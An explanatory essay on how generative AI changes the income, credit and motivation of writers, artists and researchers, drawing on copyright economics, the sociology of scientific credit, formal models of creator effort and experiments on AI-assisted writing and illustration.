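# How generative AI changes pay, credit and motivation in writing, art and research

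## How intellectual work is rewarded, and what cheap machine output changes

Generative AI is software that learns from large collections of existing work, called training data, and produces text, images, music, code or proofs on request. It reached the general public in November 2022, when OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. Anyone with an internet connection can now get a short story, a book cover or a draft research paper in minutes. Writers, artists and researchers still produce the same kinds of work, with or without the software's help, and many of them also produced some of the training data.

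Generative AI's effect on writers, artists and researchers depends partly on why they do the work. Someone who writes only for money will stop when the money stops, but someone who enjoys writing may continue anyway. Most people have both motives, and economists and sociologists had learned a good deal about such people long before generative AI.

### Money, credit and the work itself

Intellectual work brings income, credit and the satisfaction of doing it. Credit is public recognition that a person made or discovered something, which helps them advance their career and win prizes. People who study scientists call the money "gold", the reputation "ribbon" and the pleasure of solving a problem "puzzle".

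*What Motivates Academic Scientists to Engage in Research Commercialization* (Lam, 2010) applied the categories of gold (money), ribbon (recognition) and puzzle (interest in the problem) to a survey of 735 scientists at five British research universities. Money motivated fairly few of them, even though the survey was about commercial work such as patenting and founding companies. Most did this work to raise resources for their research and careers, and many enjoyed the puzzle. Scientists who wanted science kept apart from business mostly used commerce to fund their pursuit of recognition, while the keenest entrepreneurs liked both the puzzle and the money. The scientists were describing their own motives, and few people like to call themselves greedy, so the low ranking of money deserves some suspicion. The finding that motives are mixed, in proportions that differ from person to person,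 is much easier to believe.

The mix of pay, credit and satisfaction also depends on the job. A novelist who self-publishes through Amazon's Kindle store, for example, is paid only when a reader buys a book. With no salary or publisher's advance, the novelist bears the whole cost of writing and the risk that nobody buys. Credit takes the form of a pen name that readers remember, which helps sell the next book. Satisfaction also matters a lot. In *Intellectual Property and Creative Machines*, de Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Waldfogel (2024) observe that some people write novels they never publish. But they add that turning a creation into a product takes further investment, and a person who would happily write for nothing may not edit, format and advertise for nothing.

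Clients usually pay commissioned illustrators for pictures that do not exist yet, often through a licence that limits how the client may use them. An illustrator's income therefore depends on getting the next commission, and credit matters mainly because it helps bring in clients. In Creative Boom's *Illustrator pricing in 2026* (2026), a trade-press survey of about 403 illustrators, the typical day rate was £350 both in London and in the rest of the UK, and only 20% felt fairly paid. According to the University of Glasgow's *Research into artists’ earnings reveals falling incomes and significant pay disparities*, the median UK visual artist earned £12,500 a year in a 2024 report, a little over half of a full-time minimum wage. That equals about 36 days of work at £350 a day, though the two surveys asked different people in different years. CREATe, the Glasgow research centre that ran the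 larger survey, found that median earnings had fallen by almost 50% after inflation since 2010. Most of those years came before ChatGPT, so the fall alone is not evidence that generative AI reduced artists' incomes.

Shavell (2009), in *Should Copyright Of Academic Works Be Abolished?*, pointed out that academics generally earn nothing from their articles and only modest royalties from their books. They write for esteem and promotion, and universities pay their salaries. Shavell concluded that abolishing copyright in academic work would not discourage academics from writing, provided that universities or funders covered the publishers' fees. But abolishing copyright in novels would take away most of what a self-published novelist earns.

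Unlike income and credit, satisfaction does not have to come from a buyer or colleague. This makes it robust, but also easy to exploit. After a 2022 survey of 60,000 UK authors, researchers at CREATe complained that people had used authors' love of writing to justify pay that authors increasingly could not live on.

### Costly to make, cheap to copy

The income part of the story rests on copyright, and the standard economic account of copyright is Landes and Posner (1989), in *An Economic Analysis of Copyright Law*. A book has two kinds of cost. The author and publisher spend time and money once to create it, which Landes and Posner call the cost of expression. After that, each copy costs something to print and ship, or almost nothing if the copy is digital. Write *e* for the cost of expression, *c* for the cost of one more copy, *p* for the price and *x* for the number of copies that the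 author expects to sell. With a single price, the author has a financial reason to create the work only if

(*p* − *c*) × *x* ≥ *e*.

Suppose that a novel takes $20,000 worth of the author's time and that an ebook costs nothing to copy and deliver. At $5 a copy, ignoring the retailer's share, the author needs 4,000 buyers. If anyone can sell copies, competition pushes the price towards zero, and at zero no number of buyers is enough. The author must also commit the $20,000 before knowing whether the book will sell, while a copier can wait and copy only the hits.

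Copyright fixes this by letting the author forbid copying and so keep the price up. But a reader who would have paid $3 for the $5 novel goes without, even though serving that reader would have cost nothing. Strong protection also makes it more expensive for later authors to borrow plots, chords and ideas from earlier work, as all authors do. More protection therefore increases the incentive to create but reduces access. Landes and Posner treat this trade-off as the central problem of copyright law and point out that beyond some level, extra protection may reduce the number of new works.

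Copyright law compromises between incentive and access in several ways. It protects an author's expression but leaves the ideas free for anyone to use. Protection also expires, though only 70 years after the author's death. American law adds fair use, which permits some unlicensed uses. As *Market Design for AI* (Dai, Farboodi and colleagues, 2026) summarises the statute, whether a use is fair depends on its purpose, the nature of the work, the amount taken and the effect on the market for the original. Courts have begun to decide case by case whether training a model qualifies.

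Landes and Posner list three reasons some people doubt that authors need copyright, but find them insufficient for books in general. Copies may be worse than originals, copying takes time, and many authors profit from publication through prestige, consulting or a higher salary. The last reason is close to decisive for academics, and science does reward work through a different system.

### Credit in science

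The sociologist Robert K. Merton described that system over several decades, including in a 1988 essay on inequality in science. Scientists can secure a claim to a discovery only by publishing it. Anyone may then use the result, and the discoverer keeps only other scientists' acknowledgement of having got there first, which is why scientists care so much about priority. Merton traced this arrangement to the seventeenth century, when Henry Oldenburg, editor of the Royal Society's new *Transactions*, persuaded secretive researchers to publish by guaranteeing them honour for what they disclosed.

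Scientific honours are ranked. The highest is an era named after a scientist, such as Newton or Darwin. The Nobel Prize ranks somewhat lower, followed by named laws and constants, then medals and society memberships. The smallest is the citation, which Merton called a "pellet of peer recognition". A citation points readers to a source and credits its author, and failure to cite counts as theft. Merton held that recognition by peers is the basic external reward in science and that the others, including income, promotion and access to equipment, derive from it. Scientists also get the pleasure of solving the problem.

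The economist Paul David (2003), in *The Economic Logic of “Open Science”*, presented this system of rewarding discoverers with recognition from their peers as an alternative to intellectual property. It avoids copyright's trade-off because the reward does not depend on charging readers, so nobody need go without. But peers can only recognise a discoverer if they know who made the discovery, whereas a market for novels can work without readers knowing who wrote them.

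The system is also not especially fair. Merton reported that over one twenty-year period, 0.3% of publications were cited more than a hundred times, while 58% of the publications cited at least once were cited exactly once. The sociologist Stephen Cole found that among physics papers of roughly equal quality, those by better-known authors were recognized sooner.

Universities then turn recognition into jobs, and for this they need things they can count. Lim, D'Ippoliti and colleagues (2025), in *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion*, collected 532 policies on promotion to full professor from 121 countries. After weighting for the number of researchers in each country, they found research outputs among the criteria in 97% of policies, research funding in 79% and the number of publications in 61%. Citations appeared in 33% of national policies and 26% of institutional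 ones, less often than the usual complaints about metrics would suggest. These figures show how often a criterion appears, not how much weight it carries. *When promotion becomes a bounty on publications* (Gautam, 2026) describes the rules at Tribhuvan University in Nepal, where publications carry most of the marks in open competition for promotion. Candidates must have a minimum number of articles, and each author's share of the marks depends on their position in the list of names. Gautam argues that such rules encourage thin papers and penalise collaboration.

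A promotion committee counts papers partly because it cannot see ability directly. Papers used to be hard to write, so a long list of good ones suggested that the person was capable. The list served as a quality signal, which is an observable feature that evaluators use to judge ability because it was hard to produce.

### Three ways that generative AI acts on the rewards

Machine output competes with human output. As Landes and Posner explained in 1989, demand for any one work falls as the number of competing works grows. In the inequality above, *x* falls, and *p* may fall with it. This can happen through substitution or dilution. In substitution, a buyer or reader uses machine output in place of a particular kind of human work, as when a client generates a picture instead of hiring an illustrator. In dilution, new works arrive faster than spending and attention grow, so the average work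 earns less even if nobody copies it. Copyright offers little protection against either, because it covers only expression. In an example from de Rassenfosse and colleagues, a model that restates a newspaper's reporting in fresh words may draw readers away from the newspaper without reproducing a sentence.

Still, a machine-made work does not always replace a sale by a human artist, because some people who generate a picture would never have bought one. Access can even help the original work. De Rassenfosse and colleagues cite research by Nagaraj and Reimers, who found that Google's scanning of books, which let people search the text and read snippets, increased demand for the books.

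**Cheaper human work.** Generative AI also lowers *e* for novelists and researchers who use it as a tool. Taken alone, this is good news, and it even weakens the case for copyright, since a work that costs less to make needs less revenue to justify it. Something similar has already happened in music. Bringing an album to market used to cost roughly a million dollars, until cheap recording software and online distribution let musicians do it for very little, and the number of new songs rose sharply. De Rassenfosse and colleagues explain that this helped listeners more than one might expect because nobody can tell beforehand which songs will succeed, so a thousand extra attempts include a few excellent ones along with the many bad ones.

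Generative AI makes production easier for everyone at once. A novelist who can finish a book in half the time competes with other novelists who can do the same, and with newcomers who could not have finished one before, so faster production adds to dilution. The gains may also go to someone other than the writer. When Kindle publishing opened the book trade to amateurs, some of the industry's profit moved from publishers to Amazon, and de Rassenfosse and colleagues expect AI companies to take a similar position. In universities, easier production instead weakens a signal, because a polished paper is weaker evidence of a capable author once polish takes almost no effort.

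Developers build generative models from existing works, mostly without asking or paying the creators, whose unpaid work then helps produce a competitor. Older copyright rules fit this awkwardly because a model can draw on millions of books and produce something that copies none of them, whereas an ordinary pirate sells copies of a particular book. De Rassenfosse and colleagues warn that contracts with every individual creator could cost a developer more than it can afford. Future models will also need new human work to learn from, and present models threaten the income of the people who would create it.

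De Rassenfosse and colleagues conclude that lost revenue would justify stronger protection for creators, while cheaper creation would justify weaker protection. Economists have built formal models of creators' effort to work out when each effect is larger, but theory alone cannot show which is larger in practice.

### Payment and a name

Discussions of AI and creators often conflate losing payment for work with losing credit for it. Ghostwriters get only payment, and journal authors get only credit. Copyright protects payment, while norms against plagiarism protect credit and ensure that authors get, in Landes and Posner's words, "recognition, if not always royalties".

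Payment from an AI company might satisfy a novelist but do almost nothing for an academic, who wasn't selling the work in the first place. Some creators object because they dislike the idea of their work helping to build these machines, rather than because of income. Their attitude is close to what European lawyers call moral rights, which let authors control how others use their work, apart from any money in it. The 2023 song *Heart on My Sleeve* raised a related problem. Its AI-generated vocals sounded like Drake and The Weeknd, and it had 15 million views on TikTok before its removal. The song may not have infringed any copyright, but it took advantage of both singers' identities.

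*Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction in research between judging a result and giving credit for it. Castellacci and colleagues accept only in part the argument that science exists to produce knowledge, so a correct result is welcome wherever it came from. In chess, by contrast, computer help is cheating because a game exists to test the players. When a university hires someone, it uses their past papers to predict future ones, and the prediction gets worse if the committee cannot separate the person's contribution from the software's.

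Authors would help the committee by disclosing that they used AI and what they used it for, but they have reasons not to. One is that most copyright and patent offices refuse to protect work that a machine made with little human input. De Rassenfosse and colleagues think a blanket refusal encourages people to hide how much the machine did.

### Four questions for the evidence

How much generative AI changes the pay, credit and motivation of people who do intellectual work depends on the answers to four questions.

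1. **Does machine output replace human work?** A flood of machine-made titles or images does not settle this. Buyers have to switch, or their spending has to spread over more works.
2. **Do people then produce less, or produce differently?** Lower income need not mean less work from someone who mainly wants the ribbon or the puzzle. They may instead move to work that machines do badly, or use the machine and make more.
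3. **Can credit still be assigned?** Science depends on knowing who did what, and a person's name on a paper or a proof no longer guarantees that the person did most of the thinking.
4. **Can payment restore the incentive?** A compensation scheme is any rule that pays creators because their work was used to train AI or competes with its output. A one-off payment for old books may be fair to their authors, but it gives nobody a reason to write the next one unless new work earns money too.

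## What economic models predict about creators' effort

Landes and Posner's inequality is about whether an author writes a book at all. Authors also decide how hard to work on it, and economists treat this choice similarly, assuming that people keep working until a little more effort is no longer worth what it brings in.

Suppose that a creator earns *r* for each unit of effort, and that effort gets more tiring as it adds up, so that *h* units cost ½*kh*² in total. The number *k* measures how hard the work is. The next unit then costs *kh*, and the creator stops when this equals *r*, which gives

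*h* = *r* / *k*.

A creator with *r* = 10 and *k* = 2 puts in 5 units. Generative AI lowers *r* by producing competing work and lowers *k* by helping with drafting and editing. If *r* falls to 6 and *k* to 1.5, effort falls to 4. If *k* falls to 1 instead, effort rises to 6. So AI could raise or lower effort, and most of the economic models are attempts to work out what happens to *r*.

### Why creators lose out under both free use and strong rights

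Dai and colleagues apply this effort rule to a market in which one AI firm acquires work from many creators and trains on it. If the law lets the firm take all their work for free, *r* is zero and so is effort. This result isn't very informative, because the creators in the model have no readers or salary and can earn income only from the AI firm. A novelist who sells to readers loses much less from free training, at least until machine output starts to compete for those readers.

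More surprisingly, the firm in the model also underpays creators when property rights are strong, meaning that it must buy every work it trains on. Each work is an imperfect guide to the best answer to some question a user might ask, and more effort makes it a better guide. The firm combines the works and earns more when the combined answer is more precise.

When a creator's errors have nothing to do with anyone else's, each unit of effort adds the same amount to the firm's revenue, say $1. With *k* = 1, the socially best amount of effort is one full unit, the point at which the next unit would cost the creator $1. But to get *h* units the firm must offer *h* dollars for every unit, so it pays *h*² for something worth *h*. Its profit, *h* − *h*², is greatest at half a unit. The firm therefore pays 50 cents for each dollar's worth of effort and gets half the socially best amount. The only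 employer in a town does something similar when it hires fewer people than it could use in order to keep wages low.

Creators lose out in this model because the buyer has all the bargaining power. The model assumes negotiating is free, so the cost of negotiating with millions of people plays no part. If several AI firms competed for the same work, the price would rise towards $1 and the shortfall would shrink. Several firms can also train on the same novel, so its author could sell it more than once, which a model with one buyer rules out. I therefore expect the result to fit a lone illustrator much better than a large publisher.

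### The originality penalty

Most creators share habits and assumptions with others. Dai and colleagues give the example of stories in which seemingly doomed lovers end up together. They measure how closely each creator follows such common trends and call those who hardly follow them original.

Works that share a trend also share its errors, so each new work adds less than the last. If a hundred reporters cover the same event, the first report is worth a lot and the hundredth almost nothing. In a simple case where everyone follows the trend equally, *H* units of total effort give a precision of *H* / (1 + *H*). One unit gives 0.5, ten give 0.91 and a hundred give 0.99.

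A single buyer acts as if effort cost twice as much as it does, because buying more from a creator means paying more for all of that creator's effort. This cuts original creators' effort to half the ideal level. Conventional creators' effort falls less, because the value of an extra unit of their work rises quickly as they produce less. When there are very many conventional creators, that value is roughly inversely proportional to the square of their effort, so the doubled cost divides their effort by only the cube root of two, to about 79% of the ideal. Dai and colleagues call the difference between the two groups the originality penalty.

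The word "penalty" is a little misleading, since original creators in this model don't earn less per unit than conventional ones. Their output falls further short of what they would ideally produce. Nobody can observe that ideal, so the penalty is hard to test directly. It could be tested indirectly, because the model predicts that if creators gained enough bargaining power to remove the shortfall, original creators would double their effort, while conventional creators would raise theirs by only about 26%. As a remedy, Dai and colleagues propose an intermediary that bargains for all creators together and rewards originality.

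The result also holds only if the buyer can check effort or something close to it. That is plausible for computer code, which can be tested, but much less so for poems. In the model, originality always makes a work more accurate, so the model doesn't cover a novel that is merely unlike other novels, although Dai and colleagues suspect that such work would face a penalty too.

### The curse of precision

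Creators also use the AI that is trained on their work. Dai and colleagues model this over time by dividing creators into innovators, who draw on their own expertise, and rank-and-file creators, who rely on AI. In their model, as the AI improves, rank-and-file creators rely on it more and their work becomes more alike. Their new work is then less useful for training the next AI.

In the model, original work doesn't become more expensive as it gets scarcer, because the firm buys in bulk, cannot tell who is original and pays everyone the same price. Suppose the firm buys from nine rank-and-file creators for every innovator, and the rank-and-file work has become nearly worthless for training. Then only one of every ten units of effort the firm buys has much value, at most $1. The firm loses money at any price above about 10 cents a unit, so innovators who can earn more elsewhere leave.

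Once they have gone, more data from everyone else cannot make up for their absence. In convenient units, the best precision *K* that the firm can reach with unlimited rank-and-file work solves *K* = 1 / (1 + *λK*), where *λ* measures how fast creators' shared bias grows as the AI improves. The ceiling is 1 if the bias doesn't grow, ½ if *λ* = 2, and ⅓ if *λ* = 6. Dai and colleagues call this the curse of precision, because people rely on a good AI and their reliance degrades its future training data. It differs from "model collapse", in which an AI degrades by training on its own output, because here the AI keeps receiving new human work.

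The conclusion depends heavily on the single price, and Dai and colleagues acknowledge that innovators would stay if the firm could pay them separately. They also assume that the firm cares only about immediate profit and that the AI can improve only by learning from creators' work. AI models have kept improving through 2026, so if the curse exists, it has not been strong enough to stop this improvement. The first step in the argument is easier to test, since researchers can measure whether people's work becomes more alike when they use a better AI.

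### Copyright when AI competes for readers

*Copyright Policy Options for Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2024) models creators who choose how good to make a work and sell it to the readers who value it most. But people who use the AI can sometimes get the same content without buying the original, and Gans calls the probability of this "leakage". In his numerical version, a creator facing no leakage chooses a quality of 0.25. With 40% leakage, readers will pay 40% less and quality falls to 0.15, so free use reduces effort in this model but doesn't eliminate it.

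Gans considers small and large AI models separately. A small model draws on works that its developer can identify, such as a chatbot that answers questions about one television series, so the owner and developer can negotiate. They agree on the same use of the content whatever the law is, because both want the deal that makes the most money in total. Copyright changes how they split the money, since an owner who can refuse gets a better price. The owner chooses the work's quality before negotiating, so the expected price affects that choice.

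For example, if leakage stays at 40% and good content is fairly useful for training, with a value of 0.5 on Gans's scale, quality is 0.15 without copyright and 0.325 with it, while the best level for society is 0.625. In the small case, copyright always does better than no copyright, but it leaves quality well below the ideal because the creator pays the whole cost of quality and receives only part of the benefit. This broadly agrees with Dai and colleagues.

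A large model learns from so many works that nobody can negotiate over each one or know beforehand whose sales will suffer. Copyright with heavy damages then keeps the works out of training altogether. That protects creators' incentives but makes the AI worse, and it also takes leaked content away from readers who would never have paid for it. Write *g* for the training value of content and *L* for average leakage. Free use is better for society if

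*g* > *L*² / (2(1 − *L*)).

With *g* = 0.5, free use does better as long as leakage is below about 62%. Gans uses the same reasoning to explain why a teacher can learn economics from textbooks without owing the writers anything. The teaching takes away few textbook sales. In the version published in the *Journal of Law and Economics*, Gans (2026) covers only the case without negotiation and finds that paying creators after the fact for serious losses can do better than either extreme.

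Choosing between the two rules for large models therefore requires an estimate of leakage, which probably varies a lot by type of work. A reader who asks a chatbot for the main points of a business book may no longer need the book. Far fewer people would accept a plot summary in place of a novel.

### When creators can use AI too

In *Generative AI and Copyright*, Yang and Zhang (2024) model creators who choose between working by hand, using AI and producing nothing. Creators' skill is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and equals their probability of producing a good work by hand. With AI, the probability of a good work depends partly on skill and partly on the quality of the AI, so AI helps weak creators most. In the paper's illustrative numbers, working by hand costs 0.3 and using AI costs 0.05. A good handmade work earns 0.6, but a good AI-assisted one earns only 0.36 because it gets weaker copyright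 protection.

In one model, the more skilled half of creators work by hand when there is no AI, and the other half produce nothing. When a free AI of quality 0.4 becomes available, the top 26% still work by hand and everyone else uses the AI. The total number of good works rises by about 37%, but the number of good handmade works falls by about 39%. If the AI's quality rises to 0.8, only 7% of creators still work by hand.

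The model predicts that creators of moderate skill will give up handmade work first and the most skilled last, while newcomers enter at the bottom. Researchers can test this order if they can rank creators by the skill shown in their earlier work.

Yang and Zhang also ask whether AI firms should pay for training. Where older work is plentiful, as they assume for video, free training is best for society and raises creators' total income, because it gives them better tools. Text models have used up much of the older work, so they need new handmade writing, and free training gives creators no extra reason to produce it. A fee of 0.2 for each good handmade work would raise the share of creators working by hand from 26% to 49%, if the AI firm bought all such works. If the fee is too high, the firm buys nothing and the share stays at 26%. A moderate fee is best when training data are scarce.

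Copyright for AI output affects the same choice. Stronger protection makes AI-assisted work more profitable, which draws people away from handmade work and leaves less to train on. So when data are scarce, free training works better if AI output gets little protection, while a fee works better if it gets a lot. Yang and Zhang cite a finding that prices for AI art projects on major freelancing platforms fell by about 32% after an American court refused copyright to AI-generated art. This supports their assumption that protection affects what people earn from AI-assisted work.

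I put little weight on the prediction that creators' total income rises. Yang and Zhang assume that a good work earns the same however many other good works exist, so their model leaves out dilution, one of the main reasons to expect creators' incomes to fall. They also assume that buyers can tell handmade work from AI-assisted work, and that competition leaves the AI firm no profit. Dai and colleagues instead assume an AI firm with no competitors, which is part of why the two models disagree.

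### When polish stops separating strong from weak

In the models so far, creators are rewarded with money from readers or AI firms. Researchers and job applicants also use polished writing to signal quality, and AI can reduce what they gain from it even if they lose no readers.

The economist Michael Spence explained in 1973 how a costly signal can reveal ability. Suppose that an evaluator can see how polished a paper is, but not whether its author is strong or weak. One author in five is strong, and being thought strong is worth 10 units of effort to an author. Before AI, each unit of polish takes a strong author 1 unit of effort and a weak author 2. Five units of polish would take a weak author 10 units of effort, as much as being thought strong is worth, so weak authors don't bother. Strong authors need only 5, so they produce the polish and come out 5 ahead.

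AI lowers the cost of polish for everyone, but more for weak authors. If a unit of polish costs a strong author 0.6 and a weak author 0.8, the strong author needs 12.5 units to deter imitators. If it costs both 0.5, any amount that deters a weak author also costs a strong author the whole prize of 10. The evaluator can then only treat everyone as average, which is worth 10 × ⅕ = 2.

| | Cost of a unit of polish (strong, weak) | Polish needed to stand out | Strong author's net gain | Weak author's net gain |
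|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1, 2 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| AI narrows the gap | 0.6, 0.8 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 0 |
| AI closes the gap | 0.5, 0.5 | no amount works | 2 | 2 |

In the middle row, the signal still works perfectly, but strong authors lose half their gain to extra polishing. *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) derives this result in a fuller model that includes the companies selling the AI. These companies can profit from making the tool better for weak users, because strong users then have to buy more of it to stay ahead.

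In Vaccari's model, evaluators can also ask for evidence that AI cannot easily produce, such as a supervised work trial. Strong candidates provide as much of this evidence as they can and rely on polish only when they can provide no more. But trials take evaluators' time, and offering more of them doesn't always help, because the AI company may respond by selling to a different group of customers. The model also assumes that evaluators cannot see who used AI, so reliable disclosure would give them more information for judging candidates.

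Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, estimated a signalling model with data from Freelancer.com, a website where people bid for short jobs. Employers used to pay noticeably more for workers whose applications fitted the job, but stopped doing so after AI writing tools arrived. Galdin and Silbert then simulated a market in which employers learn nothing about ability from written applications. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. These percentages estimate how much losing the signal could affect hiring, not how much hiring has changed.

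### Tools that spread effort, and motives other than pay

In Gans's model, creators never use AI themselves, and in Dai and colleagues' model, AI makes rank-and-file work more alike without making it any cheaper to produce. In *Content Creation with Spillovers*, Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat (2026) focus on a benefit that both models leave out. An AI can learn from or look up one creator's good work and use it to help others improve theirs, so each creator's effort raises the quality of everyone's work. But these creators also compete for attention, so someone who works hard partly helps rivals, and someone who works less can still benefit from what others publish. Ohayon and colleagues prove that under some common ways of sharing out attention, such as giving it all to the best work, creators may never settle on a stable level of effort.

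They also assume that other people's effort never makes one's own effort less productive, and usually makes it more so. In Dai and colleagues' model, other people's effort makes a conventional creator's own effort less productive, because each additional similar work is worth less. Both assumptions seem plausible to me in different settings. A programmer gets more done when there is more shared code to build on, but a travel writer gains little from many other guides to Rome.

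These models include no motive for creative work other than rewards from buyers, platforms or evaluators. If each unit of effort also gives the creator satisfaction worth *m*, effort becomes *h* = (*r* + *m*) / *k*. If pay contributes *r* = 2 and satisfaction *m* = 8, losing all the pay reduces effort by 20%, whereas effort falls to zero in Dai and colleagues' free-use case. If pay contributes 8 and satisfaction 2, the loss reduces effort by 80%. The models' predictions about effort are therefore most reliable for people who work mainly for money.

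This still treats *m* as fixed. AI could raise it by taking over the tedious parts of a job, or lower it by taking over the enjoyable parts or making a person's contribution feel less like their own. The formula can include any of these effects, but only evidence about how people behave can show which of them occur.

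## Experiments on effort, recognition and audience attention

Psychologists have tried to measure how AI changes *m*, the satisfaction a creator gets from the work, by asking people how they felt, while economists have timed how long people kept working.

### Enjoyment after using AI

Wu and colleagues (2025) ran four experiments in which about 3,500 people did everyday writing tasks, such as a Facebook post, an email and a performance review. Some used ChatGPT for one task and then did another on their own, while the rest did both without it. Braun (2025) reports in Fortune that after using ChatGPT, people's intrinsic motivation, meaning their interest in a task for its own sake, fell by 11%, and their boredom rose by 20%. Wu and colleagues think people felt less attached to work they had not fully controlled.

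The drop in motivation appeared when people went back to working without ChatGPT, so it may not apply to someone who uses it for everything. Part of the drop could be contrast, since writing an email feels like more of a chore just after a machine has written one. Few people write performance reviews because they enjoy it, so there was also little intrinsic motivation (*m*) to lose.

Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026), in *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, surveyed 201 American and 250 British adults who used AI at least twice a week. Each person recalled two creative works they had chosen to make, one alone and one with AI, and rated both on scales from 1 to 7. In the American group, most of the works were writing or visual art, and over 70% were unpaid.

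| Average rating out of 7 | US, alone | US, with AI | UK, alone | UK, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic motivation | 4.93 | 4.08 | 4.81 | 4.21 |
| Wanting money, fame or other outside rewards | 3.47 | 3.16 | 2.96 | 3.07 |
| Feeling authentic | 6.14 | 4.95 | 6.21 | 4.97 |
| Creativity of the work | 5.40 | 4.48 | 5.36 | 4.48 |

The gap in intrinsic motivation was 0.50 standard deviations in the American group and 0.41 in the British one, which psychologists would call small to moderate. But Carson and colleagues did not control which tasks people used AI for. Someone might write a wedding speech alone and use AI for an office party flyer. That person would report enjoying the AI-assisted work less even if AI had no effect on enjoyment. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the tasks themselves, but the tasks were dull.

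Whether AI raises or lowers motivation and satisfaction probably depends on which part of the work it takes over. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, an experiment on creative writing, found that giving people a passive role in the early creative stage could reduce both their satisfaction and the quality of the work, and stronger writers may lose more. However, AI often makes students more motivated. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation* reviews several studies that found this, including one in which Iranian learners of English who had ChatGPT's help became more motivated than a control group. One possible reason is that students still do an exercise themselves after an AI tutor explains it.

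### When illustrators stop working

*Better Technology, Worse Motivation* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) measured the behaviour of 219 professional and student artists, recruited mostly through Chinese social media and art schools. Each artist had up to 150 minutes to illustrate each of two passages from well-known novels. Everyone drew the first picture without AI. For the second, 168 randomly chosen artists could use an image generator, while the other 51 worked without one. Every artist earned 100 yuan, and the best pictures won prizes of 2,000 to 10,000 yuan. Expert judges, who did not know which pictures involved AI, scored the finished pictures and snapshots taken every 15 minutes.

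Artists using AI reached an average score of 53 out of 100 after 15 minutes, a level that took an hour without it. After about an hour, further work on an AI-assisted picture hardly improved it. Among artists who used the full 150 minutes, AI-assisted pictures were not reliably better than the others. Many artists stopped early. Access to AI cut the average time by 24 minutes, and final quality was only 0.15 standard deviations higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

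Despite the paper's title, the artists seem to have cared about quality as much as before. With or without AI, artists were about 3 percentage points more likely to stop when their last 15 minutes had added 10 fewer points. AI changed how much another 15 minutes added, and the artists responded sensibly. Their satisfaction *m* may not have changed.

Chen and colleagues also stress that 36% of the artists with AI made a second picture that was worse than their first, and that most of those artists had spent less time on it. But if AI had made no difference, and practice and tiredness cancelled out, about half the artists would have scored lower on the second picture by chance. So 36% is consistent with an overall improvement, though perhaps a smaller one than the artists could have achieved by working longer.

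The artists in Chen and colleagues' experiment had AI's help and competed for prizes against people they knew nothing about. The experiment therefore tested what happens when the work gets easier, not the fall in *r* that substitution or dilution would cause. Reimers and Waldfogel (2026) also misread it in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, where they cite it as a case of incumbents, meaning creators already active before generative AI, sacrificing quality when they faced competition from AI.

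### Better stories that are more alike

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) describes an online experiment in which some writers of short stories could get ideas from a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT. Readers rated the stories written with these ideas more highly on average, but those stories also resembled one another more.

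Jo and Raghavan (2026) suspected that writers in such experiments lean on AI because nothing rewards them for standing out. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* reports two randomised trials, one asking 200 people to write a story of 250 to 350 words and the other asking 400 people to write a short sales pitch for a camera. Half of each group had a chatbot. Separately, half competed for bonuses for the most original entries, while the other half could earn bonuses for technical quality. To measure how similar the texts were, Jo and Raghavan used several programs that turn a text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content or style get similar lists.

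The chatbot still made people's work more alike. In 19 of 28 comparisons across the two trials, AI-assisted texts were significantly more similar to one another than texts by people working alone. Rewarding originality made chatbot users' camera pitches more varied on six of the seven measures, although they remained less varied than unaided pitches. In the smaller story trial, rewarding originality also mostly increased variety among chatbot users, but the difference could have been due to chance.

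Most of the extra variety seems to have come from people's own editing. People who competed on originality copied less of the chatbot's text, and story writers who spent longer on their prompts gained little from the extra time. People with more experience of AI tended to copy more, which could reduce variety if experience keeps growing.

The originality bonus went only to the top entries, whereas any story or pitch that was good enough could earn the quality bonus, so the two groups differed in how much competition they faced as well as in their goals. Still, the bonuses changed what people wrote, which gives some support to Dai and colleagues' idea of an intermediary that rewards originality.

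Chen and colleagues found no such loss of variety among their illustrations, but they compared software-generated one-sentence descriptions of the pictures rather than the pictures themselves. Two drawings with different subjects and the same glossy AI style would therefore count as different.

### Why an afternoon's task says little about a career

Jo and Raghavan paid their story writers $5 for about 25 minutes of work, plus any bonus. This guaranteed pay removed most of the risk that a self-published novelist takes, so the experiment leaves out much of how falling book prices would affect a novelist's decision to take that risk.

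Experiments also remove the author's name, so people who work partly for recognition have little reason to try hard. A mediocre picture may lose an artist a client, but in Chen and colleagues' experiment it loses them a chance at a prize.

Most of the artists working without AI were still drawing near the 150-minute limit, so with a limit of several days their pictures might have overtaken the AI-assisted ones. An experiment this short also can't show effects on careers, which would take years to appear. For example, AI could discourage teenagers from training as illustrators or give beginners less practice at drawing.

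Finally, experimenters give an AI tool to some people while the rest of the market stays the same. When every illustrator has the tool, clients may expect more pictures for the same fee. The experiments are therefore much better evidence about how people use AI than about how many people will keep making a living from creative work.

### Credit and the penalty for disclosure

Creators give themselves less credit for AI-assisted work, as the creativity ratings in the first table show. Carson and colleagues also asked the British participants to rate the quality of each work, the effort it took and how much of their love it contained. Quality ratings were only slightly lower with AI (4.92 against 5.38), but ratings for effort fell from 5.39 to 3.86 and those for love from 5.60 to 3.92.

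Carson and colleagues review experiments in which people who used AI felt less ownership of the result. In one experiment, this feeling fell more among experts than novices. In another study, people felt guiltier about using AI to write emotionally meaningful messages, because presenting the words as their own seemed dishonest.

According to the same review, audiences also like a work less, and think less of its creator, once they learn or suspect that AI was involved, though they are generally poor at telling AI-made work from human work. The effect is strongest among people who believe that creativity is uniquely human. These ratings measure approval, which is related to credit but is not the same. A reader might dislike a novel because its author used AI and still accept that the author did most of the work. Approval ratings therefore don't show how a prize committee should divide the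 credit between the person and the software.

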